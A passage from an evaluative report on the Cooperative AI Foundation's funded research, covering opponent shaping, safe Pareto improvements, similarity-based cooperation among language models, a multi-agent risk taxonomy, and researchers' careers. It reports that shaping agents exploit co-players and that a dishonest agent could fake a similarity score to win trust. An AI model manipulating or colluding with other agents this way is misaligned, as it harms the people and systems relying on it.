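- **Linked:** at least one author held a foundation award or took part in one of its programmes before the work appeared.
- **Related:** only the topic fits.

Each work gets the highest grade the evidence supports. For example, the reports on the two contests count as funded because the foundation helped to run and pay for both contests. Most funded papers had several funders, so even a funded paper might have appeared without the foundation.

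### Opponent shaping

The foundation gave Akbir Khan of University College London £10,000 in 2023 to make opponent shaping work in harder games. The resulting paper, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges the foundation's funding and gives the grant number.

Most learning agents adjust to what the other player is doing now and ignore that the other player is learning too. At the loading dock, two such agents soon settle on padding their bookings, which saves each firm about £10,000 over ten weeks. A shaping agent could instead book honestly after the other agent's honest weeks and pad after its padded ones. Suppose the other agent needs three weeks to learn that honest booking saves more, and each firm saves £1,000 a week during that time. If both agents then book honestly for the remaining seven weeks, each firm saves £3,000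 a week, for a total of £24,000 over the ten weeks.

A's shaping agent can then pad in one week out of four while B's agent stays honest, which gives A's firm an average of £3,500 a week and B's £2,250. B's firm still earns more than it would under constant padding, so its agent may never learn to retaliate.

Khan and colleagues trained an agent called Shaper to find such strategies by itself:

1. Shaper plays one episode of a game against a new co-player.
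2. The co-player changes its behaviour in whatever direction would have raised its own reward in that episode.
3. Shaper plays the next episode against the changed co-player, and so on for a fixed number of episodes, which together make up a trial.
4. At the end of the trial, the training procedure adjusts Shaper to increase its total reward over all the episodes.

Training maximises Shaper's total reward across episodes, *J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*_E, where *J*ₑ is its reward in episode *e*. Later rewards depend on what the co-player has learned, so Shaper can gain by giving up reward early to influence that learning.

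This requires two kinds of memory. Shaper needs a memory of the current episode to reward or punish the co-player, and a memory of earlier episodes to track how the co-player is changing. M-FOS, an earlier method, used two separate networks. Shaper uses a single network that keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only after a trial.

The team tested Shaper against ordinary learners in five games. The first two rows show rewards per step, and the others show rewards per episode.

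| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | −2.0 and −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| Repeated matching pennies | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| CoinGame | 0.47 and 0.26 | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a Melting Pot map | 5.56 and 5.56 | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Matching pennies on a Melting Pot map | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The fourth row shows the paper's main success. Players on this map collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, which determine how they act when they meet. Early in a trial, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect ones. This left the co-player with cooperate coins, and it earned something by using them and learned to look for more. Both players ended up earning about four times as much as two ordinary learners.

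In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper left its co-player worse off than if both had always defected. The pair's total rose from −4.0 to −2.9, but a simpler rival method that was worse at shaping reached −2.3. Better shaping therefore did not always lead to better cooperation. This supports the foundation's decision to treat such work as potentially dual-use. Khan and colleagues also write that shaping can be used for good or bad.

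Shaper's results against other shaping methods were mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma on the Melting Pot map, it earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, a simpler method that earned 20.23. Against M-FOS it earned only 7.32, and M-FOS earned 5.08. The team, which had £10,000 in funding, also found a flaw in CoinGame, a standard test for such methods. The board often shows what a player has just done, so an agent with no memory can do well.

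### Safe Pareto improvements

The foundation's first and joint-largest grant helped set up Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. The grant ran from 2021 to 2025 and was intended to develop decision theory and game theory for advanced agents. Much of the lab's work is about how agents can reach a deal when they disagree about what would happen without one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries that both want a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the disputed part either by making an announcement or by sending its navy.

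| Payoffs (A, B) | B announces | B sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters. If only one did so, international outrage would leave it with a payoff of −10, so a country acting alone always does better with a partial claim. If both did, a country that sent its navy would get 8 and one that only announced its claim would get −1.

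Suppose both countries expect the other to back down, so that each expects 5. No fixed deal can satisfy them, because the best equal split gives each 3.5. They can still agree to play a "token game", in which each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and both reveal their papers together. They promise in advance what they will then do:

- **One wrote "navy".** Both claim the whole seaway. With probability 2/3, the country that wrote "navy" sends its navy and the other announces; otherwise they swap roles. The country that wrote "navy" gets 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5 on average, and the other gets 2.
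- **Both wrote "announce".** They draw lots between two partial announcements (20%) and the two lopsided outcomes above (40% each). Each gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × (−1) = 3.2.
- **Both wrote "navy".** They toss a coin between two partial announcements and war. Each gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. A payoff of 5 stays the same, and every other payoff rises. The countries still face the same strategic choice. In the original game, sending the navy gains 3 if the other country announces and loses 10 if the other country sends its navy too. In the token game the figures are 1.8 and 6, which have the same ratio. Each country should therefore write down whatever it would have done in the original game.

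The exact definition comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the players, or agents acting for them, reach in game *G*, and let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff. A game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, with certainty,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*.

It is a strict improvement if at least one player also has some chance of gaining. Nobody has to predict Π(*G*). The argument assumes only that players never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other players do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

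Commitment is the harder requirement, because if both countries write "navy", they have to go to war on the toss of a coin, even though both would then prefer to call it off. If they expect to renegotiate then, writing "navy" becomes less risky and the two games are no longer alike. Sauerberg and Oesterheld chose promises that outsiders can check afterwards, so that courts or reputations could enforce them, but two countries may have no court that could do so.

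Commitments can also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same.

The idea itself did not come from the foundation's grant. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper is only related, since the US National Science Foundation funded it and Caspar Oesterheld had begun the work at the organisation that became the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) is linked to the foundation through Conitzer's grant, though a Future of Life Institute fellowship paid for Oesterheld's work. The seaway paper counts as funded by the foundation because Nathaniel Sauerberg thanks the foundation in it.

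The most recent step is *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). It is at least linked to the foundation, since Sauerberg is one of its PhD fellows. The paper's methods let players pay each other or destroy some of their own gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements existed much more often than with earlier methods, especially when players could make payments.

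They also propose selling a kind of insurance in reverse. Suppose there is a 1 in 36 chance that two players both refuse to back down, which would leave them with 24 less in total than their best joint result. The players could promise always to choose the best joint result and to pay an outsider 24 whenever their token game ends in a clash. The promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, to the outsider, and the players can share that sum whatever happens.

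Random games are convenient for testing but may not resemble real disputes. Players may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to adopt, which brings back some of the bargaining the method was meant to avoid.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The lab's other main idea applies to agents that know how alike they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues thank the foundation in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which indicates that it funded the paper. In their model, two owners each submit a policy for playing a game. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two are.

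One paper uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player receives 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Each policy cooperates if the reported difference between the two policies is no higher than its own threshold. The reported difference is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each owner gets 3. If owner A tries to cheat a little by choosing 0.75, the gap becomes 0.25, so A's policy cooperates half the time and B's three quarters of the time. A then gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75, which is less than before because cheating makes A's policy less like B's, and B's policy therefore cooperates less.

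The team also trained neural networks in a more complex version, where full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. In all 26 runs without preparation, the networks failed to cooperate. The team then trained networks beforehand to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. Of 28 such runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff was about −2.8. However, the networks became less cooperative as they continued to learn.

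Four years later, researchers from the lab and the Cape Town fellowship tried the idea on language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and never at 100%. The team took only ten samples for each decision, so small differences between models mean little.

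At the loading dock, honesty earns A's firm more than padding only if the two agents are similar enough. Suppose both agents plan to be honest, and A's agent thinks that if it switches to padding, B's will do the same with probability *b*. Padding then earns A's firm an expected 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*) thousand pounds, which is less than the 3 thousand from honesty if *b* is above one half. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, because A's choice does not cause B's and only gives evidence about what a similar agent will do.

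The researchers told five of the models that the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls. Most worryingly, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could therefore invent a high score to win the others' trust.

The results for scores based on real behaviour depended on which of the models' answers the researchers compared. With answers to moral dilemmas or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the gain possible from full cooperation. With answers to very hard exam questions, they hardly cooperated.

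This is the clearest case of the foundation's programmes working together. Akash Kundu and Samuel Brown thank its Cape Town fellowship, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker thank its PhD fellowship, and the lab's three authors thank the foundation itself. But Conitzer was already working on the subject, so the programmes brought new people to an existing line of research.

### The report on multi-agent risks

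The foundation's best-known publication of its own is Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It sorts the ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong into three types:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two robots that lift a table at different moments.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals miss a deal that would have helped both, as at the loading dock.
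- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents deceive each other or misjudge a bargain because each has private information |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group |
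| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours agents with undesirable traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss joint gains because neither can rely on the other, or use commitments to make threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents together offer attackers new targets and methods |

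Hammond and colleagues write that these factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The report describes possible problems, with examples and a few new experiments, one of them on coordination failures in driving. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together, as did the governance group at the 2024 retreat.

The report has 44 authors from about 30 organisations, including universities, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led the work. At least 15 of the 44 were the foundation's staff, trustees, advisers, grantees or fellows. The authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, so the long list shows wide interest more than consensus.

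The report's influence on policy is difficult to trace. The Cooperative AI Foundation claims to have influenced the European Union's Code of Practice through text it proposed for the code. Those proposals covered the same subject as the report, but their success doesn't show that officials used the report. In September 2026, the foundation announced a further memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI.

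Kundu and colleagues cite the report for the general point that strategic AI agents create new risks. The $10 million joint call of 2026 covers several of the same risks, so the report probably helped to shape it, though the foundation was involved in both.

### Papers by fellows and newer grants

NataliaFA, a member of the foundation's staff, described two of the PhD fellows' projects in seminar notices on the EA Forum, and both projects count as linked.

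Claude Formanek's project, Molten Pot, tests agents that learn from recorded data, using five Melting Pot games and about a terabyte of recordings. Formanek tested agents at three levels of social complexity and found what the notice calls a "social robustness gap". He could not have found it with standard tests of this kind of learning, because they involve no other agents.

Niklas Lauffer developed rational policy gradient, a method for adversarial training in cooperative tasks. In adversarial training, one agent improves by facing another that looks for its weaknesses. This works in chess, but if two robots have to carry a table together, the adversary can most easily make its partner fail by dropping its own end, which teaches the partner nothing useful. Lauffer's method requires the adversary to keep acting rationally, so that it exposes real weaknesses without sabotaging the task.

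Tewolde also led *CoopEval*, a 2026 test of ways to sustain cooperation between language models that is linked to the foundation. Judging by Kundu and colleagues' comparison, contracts worked best, followed by a mediator, then reputation and repeated play.

It is too early to judge the 2026 fellows by their papers, because they have had less than a year. Several of them work on collusion or oversight.

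Research from the grants is harder to trace. The Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list has a heading for selected outputs under ten of its first twelve grants. The other two, at Michigan and Washington, had only recently started. One listed output is "Collective Cooperative Intelligence", from Wolfram Barfuss's project on when large groups of agents learn to cooperate unprompted. *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, had accepted the paper, and the list links to it.

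The foundation described five grants in July 2025 and listed no outputs for any of them. One was Eugene Vinitsky's project at New York University, which was due to end that year. Vinitsky proposed to build a varied population of agents and train a new agent to adapt to any of them after a few encounters. To adapt faster, the new agent would favour strategies with short descriptions, which are quicker to learn and easier for a partner to recognise than rules with many exceptions.

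Vinitsky planned to test the agent in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for their people's welfare as well as for conquest. The agent would have to form stable alliances with unknown partners without letting them exploit it. The 2023 contest was meant to measure a similar ability, but with less attention to the welfare of the whole group. The project's entry in the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of outputs was blank in July 2025, but the foundation warned that recent outputs might be missing, so the project may have produced research that wasn't listed.

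Of the other four, Finale Doshi-Velez's grant at Harvard runs until 2027, and the projects on spite and coercion were due to end in 2026. The study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute was meant to inform diplomats and prepare a larger project, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it produced a conference paper.

### Shared credit and use by others

Three of the four funded papers passed peer review and appeared at major AI conferences. The fourth came out only in August 2026. The foundation shares the credit for all four with others.

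| Paper | Published | Other support that the researchers acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and colleagues, on similarity | NeurIPS 2023 | Polaris Ventures, Jaan Tallinn's fund, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Khan and colleagues, on shaping | AAMAS 2024 | A British research council, University College London, Oracle |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld, on the seaway | AAAI 2026 | A Center on Long-Term Risk fund, Future of Life Institute, MATS |
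| Kundu and colleagues, on language models | Preprint, 2026 | Macroscopic Ventures, Jaan Tallinn's fund |

Polaris Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures are both names of the foundation's main donor, so Conitzer's lab received that donor's money both directly and through the foundation. The papers don't show how much each route contributed, so for these papers it makes more sense to assess what the donor achieved than what the foundation added.

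Researchers outside the funded group have taken up the work less than the list of conferences might suggest. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, AAMAS 2025) extended the theory, but it isn't independent work. It came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the idea began, and Jesse Clifton was also affiliated with the foundation and joined its board in June 2025.

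Similarity between agents has attracted more outside interest. Kundu and colleagues describe independent work from 2026 by Meulemans and others, in which language model agents infer how alike they are from records of past interactions. Kundu and colleagues also report that Anthropic, when testing Claude Opus 4.7, found that more capable models were more favourable to treating their own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice, a pattern Oesterheld and others first found in 2025. Anthropic's test is better evidence of influence than another paper from the same circle of researchers would be, although Anthropic may have had its own reasons to run it.

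## Whether researchers from other fields moved in

The foundation has published the names of 51 recipients of its research grants or PhD fellowships. When they received their awards, 43 worked in machine learning or computational game theory. One studied peace and conflict, and the foundation lists none of the 51 in an economics department or law school.

Here, a researcher has "moved in" if they had done no earlier work on cooperation among AI systems and later published on it or took a job in it. An economist who studies how haulage firms share loading docks would move in only by starting to study what happens when AI agents book the docks. Putting "cooperative AI" in the title of a paper that is otherwise the same kind of work would be relabelling. A computer scientist who already builds booking agents and wins a grant to build better ones was already in the field.

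Students are harder to classify, because someone who has done no research yet can join cooperative AI without leaving another field. A growing field needs them, but they lack an experienced economist's or lawyer's knowledge of auctions, treaties or courts. Dafoe and colleagues were counting on that knowledge in 2020 when they bet on conversations between existing areas of research.

### The 51 by field

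The table counts each person once, under their main research field when they received the award. Computer scientists who study games, voting or markets count as computational game theorists, as do people who divide their work evenly between those subjects and machine learning. The fellows' fields come from the biographies that the Cooperative AI Foundation published with each cohort. Its grant lists rarely name a department, so the grantees' fields are based on the work they are known for or, for less established researchers, on the subject of the grant.

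| Field before the award | Grantees | 2025 fellows | 2026 fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and robotics | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 |
| Computational game theory and social choice | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Economics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Political science, including peace research | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **21** | **16** | **14** | **51** |

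The seven people under "other" work in psychology, cognitive science (two), complex systems, statistics, information studies and human–computer interaction. Perhaps half a dozen people could fit in either of the first two rows, but moving them would not affect the rows for economics and law. The count covers grants only up to July 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation had four more to announce, so newer recipients could change the totals.

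Nobody on the lists is mainly an economist. Two fellows have studied economics, Julia Karbing with philosophy and Jennifer Za Nzambi with computer science, but both were doing AI research by the time they won the fellowship. Some computer scientists who study games also hold second posts in economics departments, which the lists would not show.

Economists' ideas have entered the field much more than economists themselves have. In their reports on the two contests, Trivedi and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling on bargaining and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom on shared resources, while Smith and colleagues cite Schelling, John Harsanyi, Amartya Sen and Ken Binmore. Computer scientists can learn a good deal from these books and papers, but they are less likely to learn from them which results economists have since abandoned or which assumptions fail in real markets.

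The political scientist is Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala, whose grant is for measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. Hatz already led a working group on international AI governance, but coercion by AI systems is a more specific subject. If the project, due to end in 2026, leads to publications, Hatz will be a good example of a researcher moving in from another field. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the table leaves out because it is an institution, has also taken up the risks of interacting agents. These two grants total about £78,000, less than 3% of the money in the published grants.

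Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford, is another candidate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, his project with the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh builds on earlier models of how people judge causes in the physical world. It applies such models to agents that help or hinder each other. To decide whether one agent helped another, a person may imagine what would have happened without the first agent and consider what that agent seems to have intended. The project brings a psychologist's method to cooperative AI, although its main subject is human judgement.

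At most five of the 30 fellows wrote biographies that mention no earlier work on interacting agents or group decisions. All five already worked on AI.

### "New interest" among contest entrants

Trivedi and colleagues write that the 2023 contest attracted people "both with strong background and new interest in the area" and broadened the field's "intellectual diversity", but they give no survey or table of entrants' backgrounds. Nine entrants are co-authors of the report, which describes their agents in detail but not their previous research.

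The organisers made the contest easier to enter by shrinking the image of the game that agents see from 88 × 88 pixels to 11 × 11, a 64-fold reduction. They found that agents trained faster on the smaller image and performed about as well. They say this helped attract academic laboratories and independent researchers. That is plausible, but researchers with limited computing power aren't necessarily new to the subject.

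Smith and colleagues provide a little more evidence in the 2024 report, which lists the affiliations of entrants who made notable contributions. These include a Colombian bank and the Communication University of China. But an affiliation does not show what someone worked on before, and many of the entrants are listed only as "Independent". The Cooperative AI Foundation introduced one of these, Emanuel Tewolde, weeks after the contest as a doctoral student in Vincent Conitzer's laboratory.

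The claim is easy to test for 2024, because 68 participants are named as co-authors. The organisers could search each person's publications and count the people who first published on interacting agents after the contest. Until someone does this, "new interest" is an impression, and even if it is correct, it would show only that people had tried the subject for a few weeks.

### Five careers

The five people below were chosen because their public records are fairly easy to trace, so they show some of the routes people take but not how common each route is.

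**Akbir Khan** was already in the field, working on interacting agents, when the foundation gave him a grant for opponent shaping in 2023. That year he also helped develop ChatArena, software in which language models play games with each other. He helped organise the 2023 contest and co-wrote the foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The report on the contest by Trivedi and colleagues lists his affiliation as Anthropic. That job took a researcher who understands cooperation into a leading AI company, but the affiliation does not show whether he works on cooperation there.

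**Caspar Oesterheld** was working on safe Pareto improvements before joining Conitzer's laboratory, and had moved to Redwood Research by August 2026. The foundation did not bring Oesterheld into the subject, but it helped pay for some of the research and later had Oesterheld teach younger researchers at the Toronto summer school.

**Manuela Chacon-Chamorro** took part in the 2024 contest and attended the summer school in Marlow the following July. Chacon-Chamorro arrived in Marlow with a four-stage research plan: to define resilience in groups of cooperating agents, to measure it, to work out what makes agents behave resiliently, and to design agents that do. A detailed paper already covered the first two stages. The contest had closed only eight months earlier, so a doctoral project this advanced probably did not begin with it.

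**Akash Kundu** is the clearest example of someone who went from an open contest to published research. Kundu entered the 2024 contest while affiliated with Apart Research, then joined the Cape Town fellowship and became first author on the 2026 paper about cooperation between similar language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the fellowship was meant to develop junior researchers in cooperative AI, and it appears to have done so in Kundu's case. But Apart Research already worked on AI safety, so Kundu came from a neighbouring field.

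**Julia Karbing** did come from economics, and is now a doctoral student in machine learning at Oxford, working on security and deception among agents. Christian Schroeder de Witt is one of Karbing's supervisors. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, its 2021 grant to Oxford allowed Jakob Foerster's new laboratory to hire Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher. By January 2025 Schroeder de Witt was supervising two of the foundation's first 16 fellows. The grant may therefore have helped Karbing enter the field. However, Karbing had already changed fields, by retraining in machine learning, before winning the fellowship.

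Karbing's case is part of a wider pattern. In their biographies, nine of the 30 fellows (six in the first cohort and three in the second) name a supervisor who has also received a research grant from the foundation. This is probably both because the grants strengthened laboratories that then trained new people and because the foundation keeps finding good candidates among people it already knows.

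Public records also make it easier to find people who stayed in the field than people who entered a contest, lost interest and returned to their previous work. Of the 197 participants in the 2024 contest, at least three (Tewolde, Kundu and Chacon-Chamorro), or 1.5%, also took part in the foundation's fellowships or summer school. Tewolde was already in the field before the contest. The true share is probably higher, because the foundation does not publish full lists of people who attend its summer schools or take its online course.

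### What the impact report measures

The foundation's own impact report, published in March 2025, covers the period from the foundation's creation to the end of 2024. In the summary, Tilli lists seven activities but doesn't say how many people changed field for any of them. Tilli gives survey results for the summer school and the retreat, including that 74% of summer-school respondents felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field. For the fellowship, grants and contest, Tilli gives numbers of people or sums of money. The online curriculum and the work on European rules have no figures.

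Tilli acknowledges these limits, writing that many grants were still running and that it was too early to judge their long-term impact. This caution was reasonable, since at the end of 2024 the foundation was three and a half years old and had not yet announced its first PhD fellows.

According to the trustees' 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation judges its events by whether they run smoothly, include productive discussions and contribute to the field. It tracks this through surveys and review meetings. Staff can use the results to run better retreats, but an event can run smoothly and please everyone without changing what anyone works on.

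Without a record of what participants were working on when they first joined a programme, it will be difficult to tell in 2030 which of them came from other fields. The foundation could still compile this record for most participants from their application forms and CVs.

In its strategy, the foundation treats bringing new people into the field as a separate task from supporting early-career researchers already there. Its example of bringing people in is promoting the online curriculum, so the lack of figures for the curriculum matters more. The number of people who finish the course, their previous subjects and what they do a year later would be better evidence of recruitment than the number of contest submissions.

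The trustees also wrote that the first impact report would begin a process of comparing results with expectations "from year to year". That requires at least a second report, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed none on its blog by September 2026. The blog has detailed accounts of the 2026 summer school and the Cape Town fellowship, but each covers a single programme and does not follow participants over time.

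Announcing the new chief executive that month, Fernández Ashman wrote that the field "gains momentum". The field is almost certainly growing, but the announcement includes no figures, and growth is not evidence that the foundation caused it.

### Other reasons for the growth

The most obvious alternative explanation is the spread of language model agents, which gave researchers a reason to enter the field even without the foundation. When the foundation started in 2021, AI agents that negotiate or buy things for their owners appeared mostly in thought experiments and simple games. By June 2026, Google DeepMind expected that millions of agents from different organisations would soon be communicating and trading with each other.

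Language models also made the subject easier to enter. In 2021, a researcher who wanted to study cooperation among agents usually had to train them first, which took programming skill and computing power. Today a researcher can describe a dispute in English and ask several existing models to settle it. Smith and colleagues write that the growing abilities of language models shifted the field's interest from agents trained from scratch to agents that can cooperate in human settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its 2026 advertisement for a chief executive that the same change had affected it.

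DeepMind was working on cooperation well before the foundation existed. In 2017 Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and colleagues published research on learning agents in social dilemmas like the one at the loading dock. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues, including Leibo, Graepel and Kevin McKee, showed that agents cooperated better in some of these dilemmas when they were penalized for unequal rewards. Those four later helped write the 2020 paper that gave cooperative AI its name. DeepMind also built the software for both of the foundation's contests.

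The laboratory and the foundation are hard to separate because the same people work for both. Graepel, for example, is a foundation trustee and, according to Norman and Hammond, leads a Google DeepMind team working on "post-AGI futures", meaning the world after AI matches people at most tasks.

Other funders have brought people into the subject too. Five of the 30 fellows mention MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, in their biographies. One of them, Nzambi, was already studying coordination among agents there when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the 2026 cohort. Chandler Smith, a fellow from the first cohort, also had a grant from the Foresight Institute for work that included the security of multi-agent systems. Schmidt Sciences has programmes on trustworthy AI and AI agents, and the British agency ARIA has one called Scaling Trust, which aims to help many agents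 coordinate. Students who want to study interacting agents now have several places to apply, but some of these funders work with the foundation, so their effect on the field is not always independent of the foundation's.

### Whether the foundation led or followed

The case that the foundation made a difference is strongest for its early years. Its first grants, made in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, helped establish Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and Foerster's at Oxford. People from both groups now teach, supervise fellows and write papers in the field. The foundation also set up an annual summer school, which a company was unlikely to provide for outsiders. The grants to Hatz and the Stockholm institute suggest it can reach other disciplines when it tries.

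A sceptic would answer that the foundation mostly chose people who were already moving into the field. Conitzer and Foerster were established researchers who could have raised money elsewhere, and the foundation's donor directly gave Conitzer's laboratory six times as much as the foundation did. The foundation says only that its Oxford grant helped Foerster's laboratory to "scale faster". Most fellows had chosen their topics before they applied. The large rise in attention to interacting agents came after 2022, when language models gave researchers a reason to study them.

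Both sides can cite the $10 million joint call of 2026, but it is better evidence that several organisations reached the same concern together than that one of them persuaded the others. In the call's rationale, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners cite the 2021 *Nature* commentary for the benefits of cooperation between agents, and the foundation's report on multi-agent risks for the dangers. This suggests that the foundation's work helped to define the problem for much larger funders, although the commentary appeared before the foundation was incorporated. According to a notice to researchers at an Israeli university, Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), three recent papers inspired the call, and the first one listed is Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety".

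The foundation probably helped a small group of specialists grow earlier and stay better connected than it otherwise would have. It is much less likely to be the main reason so many people now study interacting agents. There is little evidence that it drew established economists, lawyers or political scientists into the field, because its published lists contain few of them.

Comparing the foundation's subject with a neighbouring one could give a rough estimate of the foundation's effect. The foundation favours research on agents with different goals over research on agents that share a goal, but language models should have made both subjects more popular. Suppose someone counted the papers on each and found the following.

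| Papers a year (invented figures) | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with different goals | 100 | 400 |
| Agents that share a goal | 100 | 350 |

If the first subject had grown only as fast as the second, it would have reached 350 papers a year instead of 400. The other 50, a sixth of the total increase of 300, would be growth that general interest in agents does not explain.

The foundation could not claim all 50, because Google DeepMind and other funders also support work on agents with different goals, and companies may have their own reasons to prefer one subject to the other. The estimate could also be too low, since some people the foundation introduced to the field may have gone on to study agents that share a goal. To find out whether the extra papers came from newcomers, the researcher would also have to check what their authors had published before 2021. This would take some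 work, but it would require only public records, not the foundation's surveys.
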